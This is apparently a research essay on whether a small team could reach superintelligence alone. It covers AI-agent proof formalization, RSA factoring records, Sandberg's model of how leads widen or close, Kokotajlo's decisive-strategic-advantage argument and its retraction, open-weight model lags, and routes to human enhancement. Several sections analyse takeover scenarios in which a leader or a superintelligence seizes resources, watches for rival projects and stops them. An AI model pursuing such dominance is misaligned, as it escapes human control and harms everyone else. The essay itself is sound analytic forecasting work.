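Before AI agents, fifteen people spent six years checking the Feit–Thompson theorem by computer, the science journalist 韩 (2026) recounts in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*. The theorem is an early step in the classification of finite simple groups. In 2026, a team of six, mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, used an AI system called FormaTheoria to check that theorem and three later ones in about seven months. One of the six, Zhou Yuan, said that a complete check of the classification was still a very long way off.

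That article appeared on 3 September, and the company Axiom Math released the complete check on 26 October. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days. The agents wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean, and the proof had to depart significantly from the published record in 34 places.

The classification project needed more people than the Fermat one. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors. If all of them had worked on each of the 24 days, the total would be about two person-years, compared with as many as 90 for the Feit–Thompson theorem alone. This comparison somewhat overstates Axiom's saving in labour because it leaves out the time its staff spent building their agents beforehand, but the saving is still very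 large.

Adding agents can shorten such a project only up to a point. One of FormaTheoria's proofs contained 30,298 statements, and the longest chain in which each statement depended on another had 458 links. If every statement took equally long, even an unlimited number of agents could finish only about 66 times as fast as one agent (30,298 divided by 458). 韩 reports that running tasks in parallel made the system 4.2 times as fast in practice. A transition that depended on a long chain of discoveries would have the same problem, however many AI researchers a team could run.

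All these projects checked proofs that people had already found. They are good evidence that agents can replace many skilled workers on a task with a clear plan and an automatic test of success, but weaker evidence that a small team could supply the ideas. AI has also supplied ideas in some cases, and Anthropic contrasts its Fermat project with recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics. Research on a new kind of AI falls between checking known proofs and finding new mathematics, because a team can test a new learning method automatically but nobody has written a 15,000-page plan telling its agents what to build.

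#### RSA numbers

An RSA number is the product of two large primes, and a common type of encryption relies on those primes being hard to recover. In 1991 the company RSA published a list of such numbers as a challenge. The table also includes a challenge from 1977 to show how the effort behind the records has changed.

| Digits | Solved | People | Machines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 129 | 1994 | Four coordinators and more than 600 volunteers | About 1,600 computers | Six months |
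| 250 | 2020 | A team of researchers | Thousands of computers | Several months |
| 260 | 3 September 2026 | One engineer with AI agents | About 4,900 GPU-days | About two weeks |
| 270 | 19 September 2026 | One researcher with Claude | Up to 2,048 GPUs | Ten days |

A GPU-day is one day's work by a graphics chip, the type that also runs most AI. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, solved the 260-digit number. In *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, the journalist Peter Hall reported that a member of the 2020 team had expected it to need about three times as much computing as the 250-digit one. Hall's article was published the day after the result, and in it he wrote that Lu had apparently used no AI. But Lu published his own technical account on 9 September, and according to kjfriedo's summary of it in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu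 pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Cognition's Devin agents helped to write the GPU code, tune its settings and organise the computation.

Lu used a known method and adapted a free program, CADO-NFS. He estimated that the computing would have cost about $414,000 at market prices, and that his changes made the most expensive stage about ten times cheaper. Working with agents, he did the work of a group of specialist programmers, but he needed the program that earlier specialists had written.

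Stephen Weis of Anthropic reported the 270-digit result in a short post, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), which gives the two primes so that anyone can check them. technews (2026) adds in *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* that Claude converted CADO-NFS to run on GPUs and managed the computation. The job used about 30 GPU-years over ten days, an average of about 1,100 GPUs. At the price Lu assumed, it would have cost roughly $925,000, but Weis ran it in the gaps between Anthropic's regular jobs, so the real cost to the company was probably much lower. Ivezic (2026) explains in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that ordinary computers still can't break the far longer keys that most websites use.

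### Who directs, who contributes and who can refuse

In 1994 the coordinators had to persuade more than 600 people to lend their machines, and any of them could have refused. In 2026 Weis needed permission from only one employer. Although the calculation was much harder, far fewer people could have stopped it, because a single company owned all the machines.

"Alone" can therefore refer to who directs a project or to everyone who contributes to it. One person directed the Fermat project, but many thousands contributed, including Wiles, the volunteers behind Mathlib and the workers in the chip factories. Most of them had no say in how their work was used. Wiles couldn't withdraw his proof, and a factory worker in Taiwan doesn't decide what a customer does with a chip.

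A team trying to start the transition could ignore contributors of this kind, but not people whose help it still needed and who could withhold it. A company that rents out its model can close the team's account, a data centre can cut off access to its computers, and a government can refuse an export licence for the next batch of chips. The team can reduce this dependence by downloading a model whose developers have published its parameters, such as DeepSeek's V3, and by buying its own hardware. After that it needs little from outside except electricity.

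Whether this independence lasts depends on how long the transition takes. A team that finishes in weeks needs nothing more from the chip makers after delivery, but one that takes ten years will probably want several new generations of chips, and the suppliers can refuse each time. So the spike's supporters can accept everything Sandberg said about the minimum group if they are right about speed. If the transition takes as long as he expected, the people of the small nation must stay willing to help the team.

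The 2026 results also change the rough estimate of Sandberg's minimum. If agents could do the writing, calculating and programming that make up the work of nine in ten of the 10,000 specialities, the remaining 1,000 would still need 100 people each. That makes 100,000 people, which is much smaller than a nation but far larger than a small team. Most of them would work in factories, mines, laboratories and power stations, where agents have so far replaced few workers.

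These numbers are for teams that build a machine. A team that wants to enhance its own members has more people to persuade, starting with volunteers for its first trials. Den Otter's group would have needed gamers willing to upload before anyone else, and AI agents, however many, could not have consented for them.

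## Whether a lead widens or closes

A team that has all the people and chips it needs can still lose its lead before it becomes superintelligent. Its rivals read its papers, hire its staff and copy its products. Whether it stays ahead depends on how fast it improves through its own work and how fast others learn what it knows.

### Sandberg's equation

Sandberg turned this race into an equation in February 1998, in the same post that discussed the have-nots. Each of N players has a capability Y, and the capability of player n grows at the rate

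Y′ₙ = k·Yₙ + l·(ΣYᵢ − N·m·Yₙ)

Here k is the growth from a player's own work, l is the speed of diffusion (how quickly knowledge spreads between players), and ΣYᵢ is the total capability of all players. The variable m measures how much a player loses by sharing. It is close to 0 when somebody posts a discovery on the internet, because they still have it afterwards. At m = 1, sharing is like handing over money, where whatever one player gains another loses.

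Subtracting one player's equation from another's shows how the gap between them changes. The sum is the same in both equations, so it cancels, and the gap grows at the rate k − l·m·N. Adding all N equations shows that total capability grows at k − l·m·N + l·N. This is faster by l·N, so the gap shrinks relative to the total at the rate l·N, whatever k and m are.

Suppose k is 0.1 and l is 0.01 per year. Of ten players, the leader starts at 2 and the other nine at 1. The table shows their levels after 20 years. The time lead is how long the others need to reach the leader's current level.

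| Sharing | Leader | Each of the others | Gap | Ratio | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (l = 0) | 14.8 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 2 | 6.9 years throughout |
| Free (m = 0) | 66.7 | 59.3 | 7.4 | 1.12 | Falls from 3.3 years to 7 months |
| Costly (m = 1) | 9.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 1.12 | Falls from 6.5 years to 14 months |

Free sharing makes everyone much more capable, including the leader. The leader's relative advantage falls from 100% to 12%, but the absolute gap grows from 1 to 7.4, exactly as it would without sharing.

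Sandberg concluded that absolute differences would probably grow, however much the leaders helped the rest. He contradicted himself about free sharing (m = 0), writing that the differences would remain but not grow, and then deriving an equation in which they grow at the rate k. The equation is right, but it makes the outlook seem worse than it is, because the ratio usually matters more than the absolute gap in a war or a market. A leader at 66.7 would face nine others with a combined 534. The absolute gap matters more if a fixed amount of extra capability lets the leader do something nobody can defend against.

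In the model, costly sharing leaves the leader with a capability of 9.0, less than the 14.8 it would have reached alone. In general, the leader gains from contact, and so would want to share, as long as m times its own capability is below the average capability of all the players. If m is 0.1, the leader gains until its capability reaches ten times the average.

One weakness is that l is the same for every pair of players. Later in 1998 Sandberg suggested that people with advanced knowledge might trade it mainly with each other, since others have little to offer in return. The leaders would then stay close together while everyone else fell behind. He also thought a leading group might break up, because differences among its own members would grow fastest of all. Den Otter's contract group would face this risk. If technology has a ceiling, however, growth slows as players approach it, and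 the stragglers eventually catch up.

### Growth that outruns sharing

In Sandberg's equation, everyone's own work adds the same percentage each year. If each improvement instead makes the next one easier, a leader can grow by a larger percentage than its followers. For example, if Y′ = 0.1·Y² and nothing is shared, a leader that starts at 2 reaches 10 after four years, while a follower that starts at 1 reaches only 1.7. After five years, the leader reaches infinity and the follower reaches 2.

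The follower is on the same path, five years behind. The time lead never changes, but the leader can achieve more and more in five years. Even a short lead in time eventually becomes an enormous lead in capability. If the follower is only three months behind, the leader is 1.25 times as capable a year before the infinite point, 4 times as capable a month before, and 14 times as capable a week before. Real growth has to fall below the curve at some point, but it might not do so until the leader is too far ahead to catch.

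Sharing helps less here because the leader keeps speeding up while knowledge spreads at a fixed rate. With free sharing at the rate in Sandberg's example, players of similar capability move further apart once their own work adds more than about 10% a year (l·N). Knowledge would have to spread faster as research sped up to keep the group together. Sandberg thought intelligence amplification might speed up both, but left open which effect would be stronger.

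### Technologies that end the race

Some list members imagined a "dominant technology" that would give its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. They suggested nanotechnology, superintelligent AI and nuclear weapons. Sandberg set demanding conditions for one:

- No other technology can stop it, and neither can simple measures such as hiding or infiltration.
- Its owner is far enough ahead to prevent anyone from developing it or a competing technology.
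- The owner can detect attempts to do so.
- The owner is willing to use it to gain control, even if desperate opponents might strike back irrationally.

Nuclear weapons failed this test. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949, but it could not control development elsewhere. American intelligence thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in 1953, so the US did not meet the detection condition, and it was unwilling to start a war to keep its monopoly. Sandberg expected superintelligence and nanotechnology to be similar, because competing groups and early prototypes would exist before anyone had a finished version.

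A superintelligence might meet some of these conditions more easily than a bomb does, because it could watch for rival projects and work out how to stop them, whereas a bomb is only useful for threatening them. The willingness condition would still depend on what the owner or the machine wanted.

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) explains how a lead could become permanent even though technology always spreads. An agent that gets ahead by luck may make its lead irreversible if it seizes resources or rebuilds its own hardware before the others catch up. But Takahashi doesn't think a slight advantage would be enough. Predicting what rivals will do often takes exponentially more computation as the problem grows, so the leader might need orders of magnitude more computing power than anyone else.

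### Kokotajlo's argument and his retraction

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, thought a short lead could be decisive even in a gradual takeoff. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, started from Christiano's prediction that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. The argument goes like this:

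1. Several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of three years to about four months should be worth as much as thirty years was then.
3. Technology projects often have leads of that length.
4. A project can keep its lead by keeping its discoveries secret.
5. So there is at least a 30% chance that one project will be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

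He supported the first step with examples such as the iron-hulled steamships that by 1860 had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete. He added that he was not a historian.

Kokotajlo used a simple model to answer the common objection that one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, every project can use all published discoveries plus its own secret ones. Suppose there are 1,000 published discoveries, the leader has 100 secret ones, and twenty rivals have 50 each. The rivals hold ten times as many secrets between them, but each can use only 1,050 discoveries, while the leader can use 1,100. The rivals could pool their secrets, but he thought this would be harder than organising a trade embargo.

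He also doubted that leaks would speed up as much as research, because people would still run the companies. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to make a bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole economy was much harder to seal than one AI project.

The arithmetic in his own scenario is weak at one point. The leader's advantage shrinks from a year to six months, which he compared to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. Multiplying six months by 10 to 100 gives 5 to 50 years, and the low end of that range is well short of the thirty years he said the leader needed.

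Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he described in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A lead of 100 ideas is worth a year if rivals find 100 ideas a year, but only about five weeks if they find 1,000. He compared two projects that keep everything secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If most of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were also pushing both cars equally. The distance still grows slightly, but the lead in seconds shrinks sharply.

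The table above has the same pattern. With free sharing, the gap in capability grows sevenfold while the time lead falls from 3.3 years to seven months.

Kokotajlo now thought that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the 20th century. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive if a project could keep it, and that leads of this length are common. He also suggested that one company might keep its lead if it was doing about 30% of the important research when a multi-year takeoff began.

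A commenter asked whether the lead in ideas might decide who can dominate, in which case the retraction goes too far. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". The answer probably depends on how the lead is used. A company that wants to sell the best product can tolerate a shrinking time lead, but one that wants to disarm its rivals needs enough time to do it.

### How far behind the followers are

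The best measurements of how quickly others catch up come from language models. Researchers usually compare the strongest closed models, which only their developers can run, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese and most of the leading closed ones are American, so this comparison also roughly measures the gap between the two countries.

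*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and averages the lag over several months. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate for the same skill.

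| Source | Date in 2026 | What the models are compared on | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January–May | General capability | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter test |
| AISI | July | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December | General capability, best Chinese open model | 3 months |
| Raschka | December | General capability, best US open model | 6 months |

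The real lag may be longer. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* puts it at roughly 8–10 months on private tests, whose questions developers can't see, and 4–6 months on public ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models may try harder to raise their scores on public tests.

Estimates disagree on whether the lag is growing. In the same 17-benchmark comparison, it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. But *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds it widest in December 2024, at nearly ten months for DeepSeek's V3, and much smaller since. V3 and R1 came out less than a month apart and differ mainly in that DeepSeek had trained R1 to reason, so adopting one new method removed months of lag. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes this as a cycle in which a leading company pulls ahead with an advance, and others then work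 out how it was done and close the gap.

The reported performance gap between US and Chinese AI has shrunk fast. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3%. But such figures can shrink merely because a test has a maximum score. If the leader goes from 90 to 98 out of 100 and the follower from 80 to 95, the gap falls from 11% to 3%, even though the follower goes from making twice as many mistakes as the leader to two and a half times as many.

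Results also vary by skill. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model, Kimi K3, that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. A model can do well on general benchmarks and still be worse at hacking, so this doesn't refute Amodei. Epoch AI's October estimate for hacking is within his range, and CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

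The leader's closest rivals are other developers of closed models. In Epoch AI's May data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark all scored between 155 and 158, while the best open model scored about 152. To make the transition alone, one of these companies would first have to pull ahead of the other three.

### What distillation does to a lead

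A follower can save much of the work by distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. It doesn't need the leader's code, training data or parameters, and it benefits from the leader's expensive experiments without having to run them. In Sandberg's equation, distillation raises l whether or not the leader wants to share.

The method is better for catching up than for overtaking. The answers mostly teach what the stronger model can already do, so a follower needs its own research to go further. It also has to wait until the leader lets outsiders use the model.

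Analysts disagree about how much followers rely on distillation. SemiAnalysis thinks distillation makes secrets harder to keep. The newsletter Interconnects argues that it contributed relatively little to Kimi K3 at most, and credits Moonshot's own work on data, algorithms and training. If so, stopping distillation would lengthen the lag only modestly. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, but that figure reflects limits on chips as well as a crackdown on distillation.

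Something must be helping the followers stay close, because they have far less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet AISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as an Anthropic model released four months earlier, and about as well on longer simulated attacks as one released almost seven months earlier. If each company had depended only on its own experiments, Zhipu should have fallen further and further behind. Published research, distillation, staff who change jobs, and more efficient methods could all explain why it did not, but the lag figures don't show how much each contributed.

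### Models that nobody outside can use

All these comparisons use release dates, but Epoch AI and Raschka both warn that the leading companies may have had stronger models earlier. For example, outsiders could not use the model that wrote Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Suppose a company uses its best model internally for six months before releasing it, and a follower matches it three months after that. Measured from the release, the lag is three months, but the leader's own researchers had the model nine months before the follower matched it. Followers also have unreleased models, which reduces the true gap. But a leader has more reason to hold a model back, both for safety and because rivals can distil a released model.

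Holding models back therefore makes it harder for rivals to catch up by copying them, which is one of the main ways a lead closes. But it also reduces the leader's income, and a company that has to pay for its next data centre can't go long without customers. The leader could sell a weaker model and keep the best one for its own research, which would bring in money while giving rivals only the weaker one to copy. Staff could still leave or talk, and the basic idea might be enough for a well-funded rival to catch up.

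### Which kind of race this is

AI companies are best described as a group that moves together, with the followers a roughly constant few months behind the leader. Epoch AI estimated a lag of three months and about 7 points on its index for January 2023 to October 2025, and of four months and 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11 points) for early 2026. These measurements don't fit a runaway leader, since companies with much less compute have stayed within months of the frontier. They don't clearly fit Sandberg's free sharing either, because in his model the time lead keeps shrinking.

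If progress speeds up, a lead of the same number of months becomes more valuable. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models 1.9 times as fast as before, and the rest of the frontier has sped up as much, a three-month lead contains nearly six months of progress at the old pace. Epoch AI's index shows the gap widening much less than that, but its latest estimate ends in May.

Whether the present lag of a few months is enough to produce a lone winner depends on how long the transition takes. If it takes days or weeks, as Clemmensen expected, the leader could finish before its rivals reached the starting point. If it takes Sandberg's few years, rivals would be able to copy most of the steps, making a lone winner unlikely.

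A small team can keep close to the frontier by downloading a model only months behind the best. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year. But if the team discovers a way to improve language models and then publishes or sells it, companies with thousands of times its budget can use it too, and the winner would most likely be one of them.

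A small team's best chance of staying ahead would be a new design that nobody else was watching, like the one Byrnes describes. The lag between language models is weak evidence of how long such a secret would last, because rivals can't distil a model they have never been able to question. But a design simple enough for a few people to train on a gaming graphics card would also be unusually easy to copy, and a single member who left could take most of the team's lead with them.

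## How far and how fast people themselves could be enhanced

A team whose members became superintelligent themselves would be much harder to copy than one with a secret design, because the advantage would be in their minds. The main routes are embryo selection, gene editing, brain implants and mind uploading.

*SRG 4*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the biological routes, includes his suggestion that genetic technology might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. But choosing or editing embryos would make only the team members' children smarter, not the members themselves.

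### Choosing embryos

In embryo selection, a fertility clinic fertilises several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. A program adds up the estimated effects of many genetic variants to give each embryo a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as IQ. The parents then choose the embryo with the best score, and the clinic implants it.

The gain depends on how many embryos there are and how good the score is:

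gain in IQ points ≈ 10.6 × r × i(n)

Here r is the correlation between the score and IQ, so r² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The other factor, i(n), is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, but siblings have only half the genetic variance of the population, so we divide 15 by the square root of 2 to get 10.6.

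Shulman and Bostrom made the best-known early estimate in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they assumed a spread of 7.5 points among siblings and simulated ten million couples. The table compares their results with what the formula gives for three weaker predictors.

| Embryos | Shulman and Bostrom | Score explains 19% | Score explains 14% | Score explains 4.9% |
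|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 11.6 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 15.0 | 12.9 | 7.6 |

Shulman and Bostrom's figures correspond to selecting embryos with a genetic score that explains half of the variation in IQ, far more than any score so far has explained. Even with such a score, choosing from ten times as many embryos would raise the gain only from 11.5 points to 18.8. They concluded that embryo selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years.

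The 19% comes from Nucleus Genomics, an American start-up that released new prediction models in September 2026. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company expects a difference of 14.3 IQ points between the best and worst of ten embryos. For parents who would otherwise have picked at random, the relevant difference is between the best embryo and an average one, which the company puts at 7.2 points.

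A critical essay, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, estimates that current scores explain 4.9% of the variation in IQ within families, and that even an ideal score based on the usual genetic data would explain only 14%. Nucleus's figure is above that supposed ceiling, and part of the reason may be how intelligence is measured. Large genetic databases often rely on tests that take a few minutes, and a noisy test makes any predictor look worse than it is. Researchers who correct for the noise get higher percentages.

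The predictor also has to predict differences between siblings. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early studies mixed up the effects of genes with those of growing up in a well-off family. A score based on such studies can predict which strangers will do well and still not help parents choose between two embryos that would grow up in the same home.

Most couples won't get the full gain. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern estimated that the best genetic score available in 2016 would add about 3 IQ points if parents could choose freely among ten embryos. But IVF patients typically have about five embryos, and the best one may not survive storage or may fail to implant. These limits lowered the estimate to between 0.4 and 0.7 points. Better predictors have since raised it, but the same limits still reduce the gain.

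Nobody has measured the effect of polygenic selection in adults, because the first child selected this way was born only in 2020. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said that clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening as a clinical service. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, an American self-regulatory body, found that the company Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify the embryo with the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal.

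A few rich couples could use embryo selection without anyone noticing, but a team that wants exceptionally clever members would do far better to recruit them than to wait for 7-point IQ gains in its children. One person in a thousand already scores about 46 IQ points above average.

#### Many generations in a dish

*How to Make Superbabies* also finds that the gain from choosing among more embryos diminishes. It estimates a gain of 10.5 IQ points with a hundred embryos and only 11.5 with two hundred, and concludes that we need a better technique. One candidate is iterated embryo selection, which Carl Shulman first described in 2009. Technicians would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom thought a round might take six months or less. They estimated a total gain of under 65 points after five rounds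 of choosing one embryo in ten, and under 130 after ten rounds.

Those larger numbers warrant caution because an IQ score ranks a person against other people, and someone at 230 would have no peers to be ranked against. The estimate also assumes that the effects of genetic variants keep adding up far beyond any combination that has ever occurred in a human.

According to the EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle to the method is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Researchers have bred mice this way. Gwern thought the full human procedure was more than ten years off and might cost between $1 million and $100 million, which a rich private group could afford. The method needs many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children might be only distantly related to the parents who raised them.

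### Editing genes

Selection can only choose among variants the parents carry, while editing could add others. In 2026 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported the most accurate editing of human embryos so far. They used base editing, which changes single letters of DNA, instead of the older CRISPR method, which cuts both strands and relies on the cell to repair the break.

When the team posted its first results online in June, Zimmer (2026) reported that it had found none of the extensive damage associated with CRISPR. The version *Nature* published in September was less reassuring. AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) describes experiments in which every cell of the embryo carried the intended change. But the gene-editing tools also made unplanned changes elsewhere, and sometimes deleted large pieces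 of chromosomes, though much less often than CRISPR does. Egli said the method could not currently be used safely in the clinic.

Egli's team edited three genes, which affect cholesterol and haemoglobin. Egli guesses that an embryo could take changes to three, four or perhaps five genes before the risk of failure became too great. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) note in *Heritable polygenic editing* that a variant linked to a complex trait typically shifts it by less than about 1% of a standard deviation. For IQ that is at most about 0.15 points per copy, or 0.3 if the editor changes both copies. Five edits would add about 1.5 points at best, and adding 15 points would take at least 50 edits.

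Visscher and colleagues think editing tens or hundreds of variants might become technically possible in about 30 years. Their models predict very large effects on some diseases, such as cutting the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's from 5% to under 0.6% by changing the ten variants most strongly associated with it. But they modelled diseases and measurements such as blood pressure, not intelligence, and some of the biggest effects come from rare protective variants. Researchers know of no such variants that greatly raise intelligence. They also mostly don't know which variants cause a difference and which merely sit near the cause on the chromosome. This matters little for selection, but editing a variant that isn't the cause wouldn't have the intended effect.

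A small team could make a simple edit to human embryos in private. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui secretly edited embryos to try to make children resistant to HIV. He says that three healthy children resulted, although nobody has checked this independently. The Chinese authorities imprisoned him for three years. However, a single edit would have no noticeable effect on a child's intelligence.

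#### Editing an adult

Editing adults would suit a team much better, since its own members would benefit. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* reports that gene-editing treatments are already in clinical use. Zimmer mentions that in 2025 doctors used custom-made base editors to treat a baby with a potentially lethal disorder. Those editors had to reach the liver, which takes up injected particles readily.

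In December 2023 two writers on the forum LessWrong, GeneSmith and kman, proposed raising adults' intelligence by editing hundreds of gene variants in their brain cells. The gene-editing molecules would have to cross the barrier that keeps most large molecules in the blood out of the brain, then reach a large share of its 86 billion neurons. Even if that worked, many of the relevant genes may act mainly while the brain is growing, so editing them in adulthood would achieve little. No one has tested the idea in people.

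### Brain implants

A brain implant could enhance an adult immediately. The best results so far come from people who are paralysed. In 2024 Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, moved a computer cursor by thought at about 8 bits per second, close to the speed many people reach with a mouse. Neuralink had 21 people in its trials by January 2026.

Speech implants are faster. Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2023 that a woman who could no longer speak clearly produced 62 words a minute by trying to say them, though about one word in four was wrong. A year later, Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reached about 97% accuracy with another patient at roughly half that speed. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute.

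These devices read signals that the brain already produces when it tries to move a hand or a mouth. They restore a lost ability but don't improve the patient's thinking. In a 2025 paper, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech estimated that people act on information at only about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, playing a video game or solving a Rubik's cube. If they are right, even a perfect connection would help a healthy person very little, because the brain itself sets the limit. Clemmensen's human–computer pair would therefore face much the same limit if an electrode replaced the joystick.

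The brain may do much more than it can express, and a better interface might reveal it, but so far this is speculation. To improve thinking, an implant would probably have to send useful signals into the brain, which is harder than reading them out because nobody knows how the brain encodes ideas.

The best evidence that people can be enhanced at all concerns memory. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, while epilepsy patients did a memory task. They then stimulated the same region with patterns based on each patient's successful attempts, and performance rose by about 35%. The group was small, the task was narrow, and people with epilepsy often already have memory problems. The method also copied patterns that the patient's brain could already produce.

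Scale is another difficulty. Neuralink's first implant had 1,024 electrodes, or one for every 84 million neurons in the brain. A private team could perhaps find a surgeon willing to operate on healthy people in a country with loose rules, but no device at present would make the risk worthwhile, and people can already get help from an AI by reading a screen.

### Uploading

Uploading a person would require a map of their brain, a good enough account of how its parts behave, and a computer able to run the resulting model. Researchers have made the most progress on maps, but only for very small brains.

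The first complete wiring map of a nervous system, that of a worm with 302 neurons, appeared in 1986. In 2024 a large consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Software traced most of the wiring from electron-microscope images of thin slices. Correcting its mistakes by hand took about 33 person-years. In 2025 another consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, containing around 200,000 cells and 523 million connections.

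Philip Shiu and colleagues have already used the fly map to build a limited working simulation. They gave every neuron the same simple equation and used the map to set which neurons affected which. When they switched on the simulated cells that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons that make a real fly extend its mouthparts. The model could not learn, and it had none of the mapped fly's memories.

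The mouse researchers had recorded the activity of tens of thousands of neurons before slicing the tissue. They trained an AI model that predicted well how those neurons would respond to new videos. In 2025, another group, including the Allen Institute in Seattle, simulated a whole mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons on a Japanese supercomputer. The simulation used general data to model a typical mouse cortex rather than a particular animal's, and it ran about 32 times slower than real time.

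A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. At the fly project's rate, correcting a map of a human brain would take about 20 million person-years. Between the worm map and the fly map, the number of neurons in the largest complete map doubled about every 4.3 years, and reaching a human brain would take another 19 doublings. At that pace, the first human map would appear a little after 2100. Better AI could make it happen much sooner, because software could do nearly all of the correcting, but someone would still have to slice and image more than a million cubic millimetres of tissue.

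A map of a brain's wiring might not be enough to simulate it. Researchers have had the worm's wiring for forty years but haven't simulated everything the worm does, partly because wiring doesn't show how strong each connection is or how chemicals in the brain change its behaviour.

Running an upload could also take a lot of computing power. In a 2008 study, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that running a human brain in real time would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second if fairly simple model neurons were good enough, and 10²² if more biological detail were needed. An Nvidia H100 chip does roughly 10¹⁵, so a single upload would need about a thousand chips on the first estimate and ten million on the second. Den Otter's plan for members to upload simultaneously would multiply that number by the size of the group.

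### Which routes could speed themselves up

An intelligence explosion requires the people produced by one round of enhancement to help with the next. The time this takes differs greatly between routes.

| Route | Time before a round can help with the next | What a small private team lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing or editing embryos | 20–25 years | A method with a large effect |
| Iterated embryo selection | About 5 years in the laboratory, then 20–25 | Human eggs and sperm made from stem cells |
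| Editing adults | Perhaps a few years, if it worked | A way to edit enough brain cells |
| Brain implants | Several years for each new device | A device that improves thinking |
| Uploading | Possibly days, after the first upload | A brain map, a working model and enough chips |

The philosopher David Pearce argued in 2012 that biology could produce an explosion of its own. In *The biointelligence explosion*, he calls humans "organic robots" who will learn to rewrite their own genetic source code:

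1. People will begin by editing single genes, then groups of genes, and eventually hundreds at a time.
2. Narrow AI, which is good at particular tasks, will help them to find and fix faults in the genome.
3. The enhanced people will be better at improving both the genome and the software.
4. So each round will make the next one easier, and humans will become superintelligent themselves.

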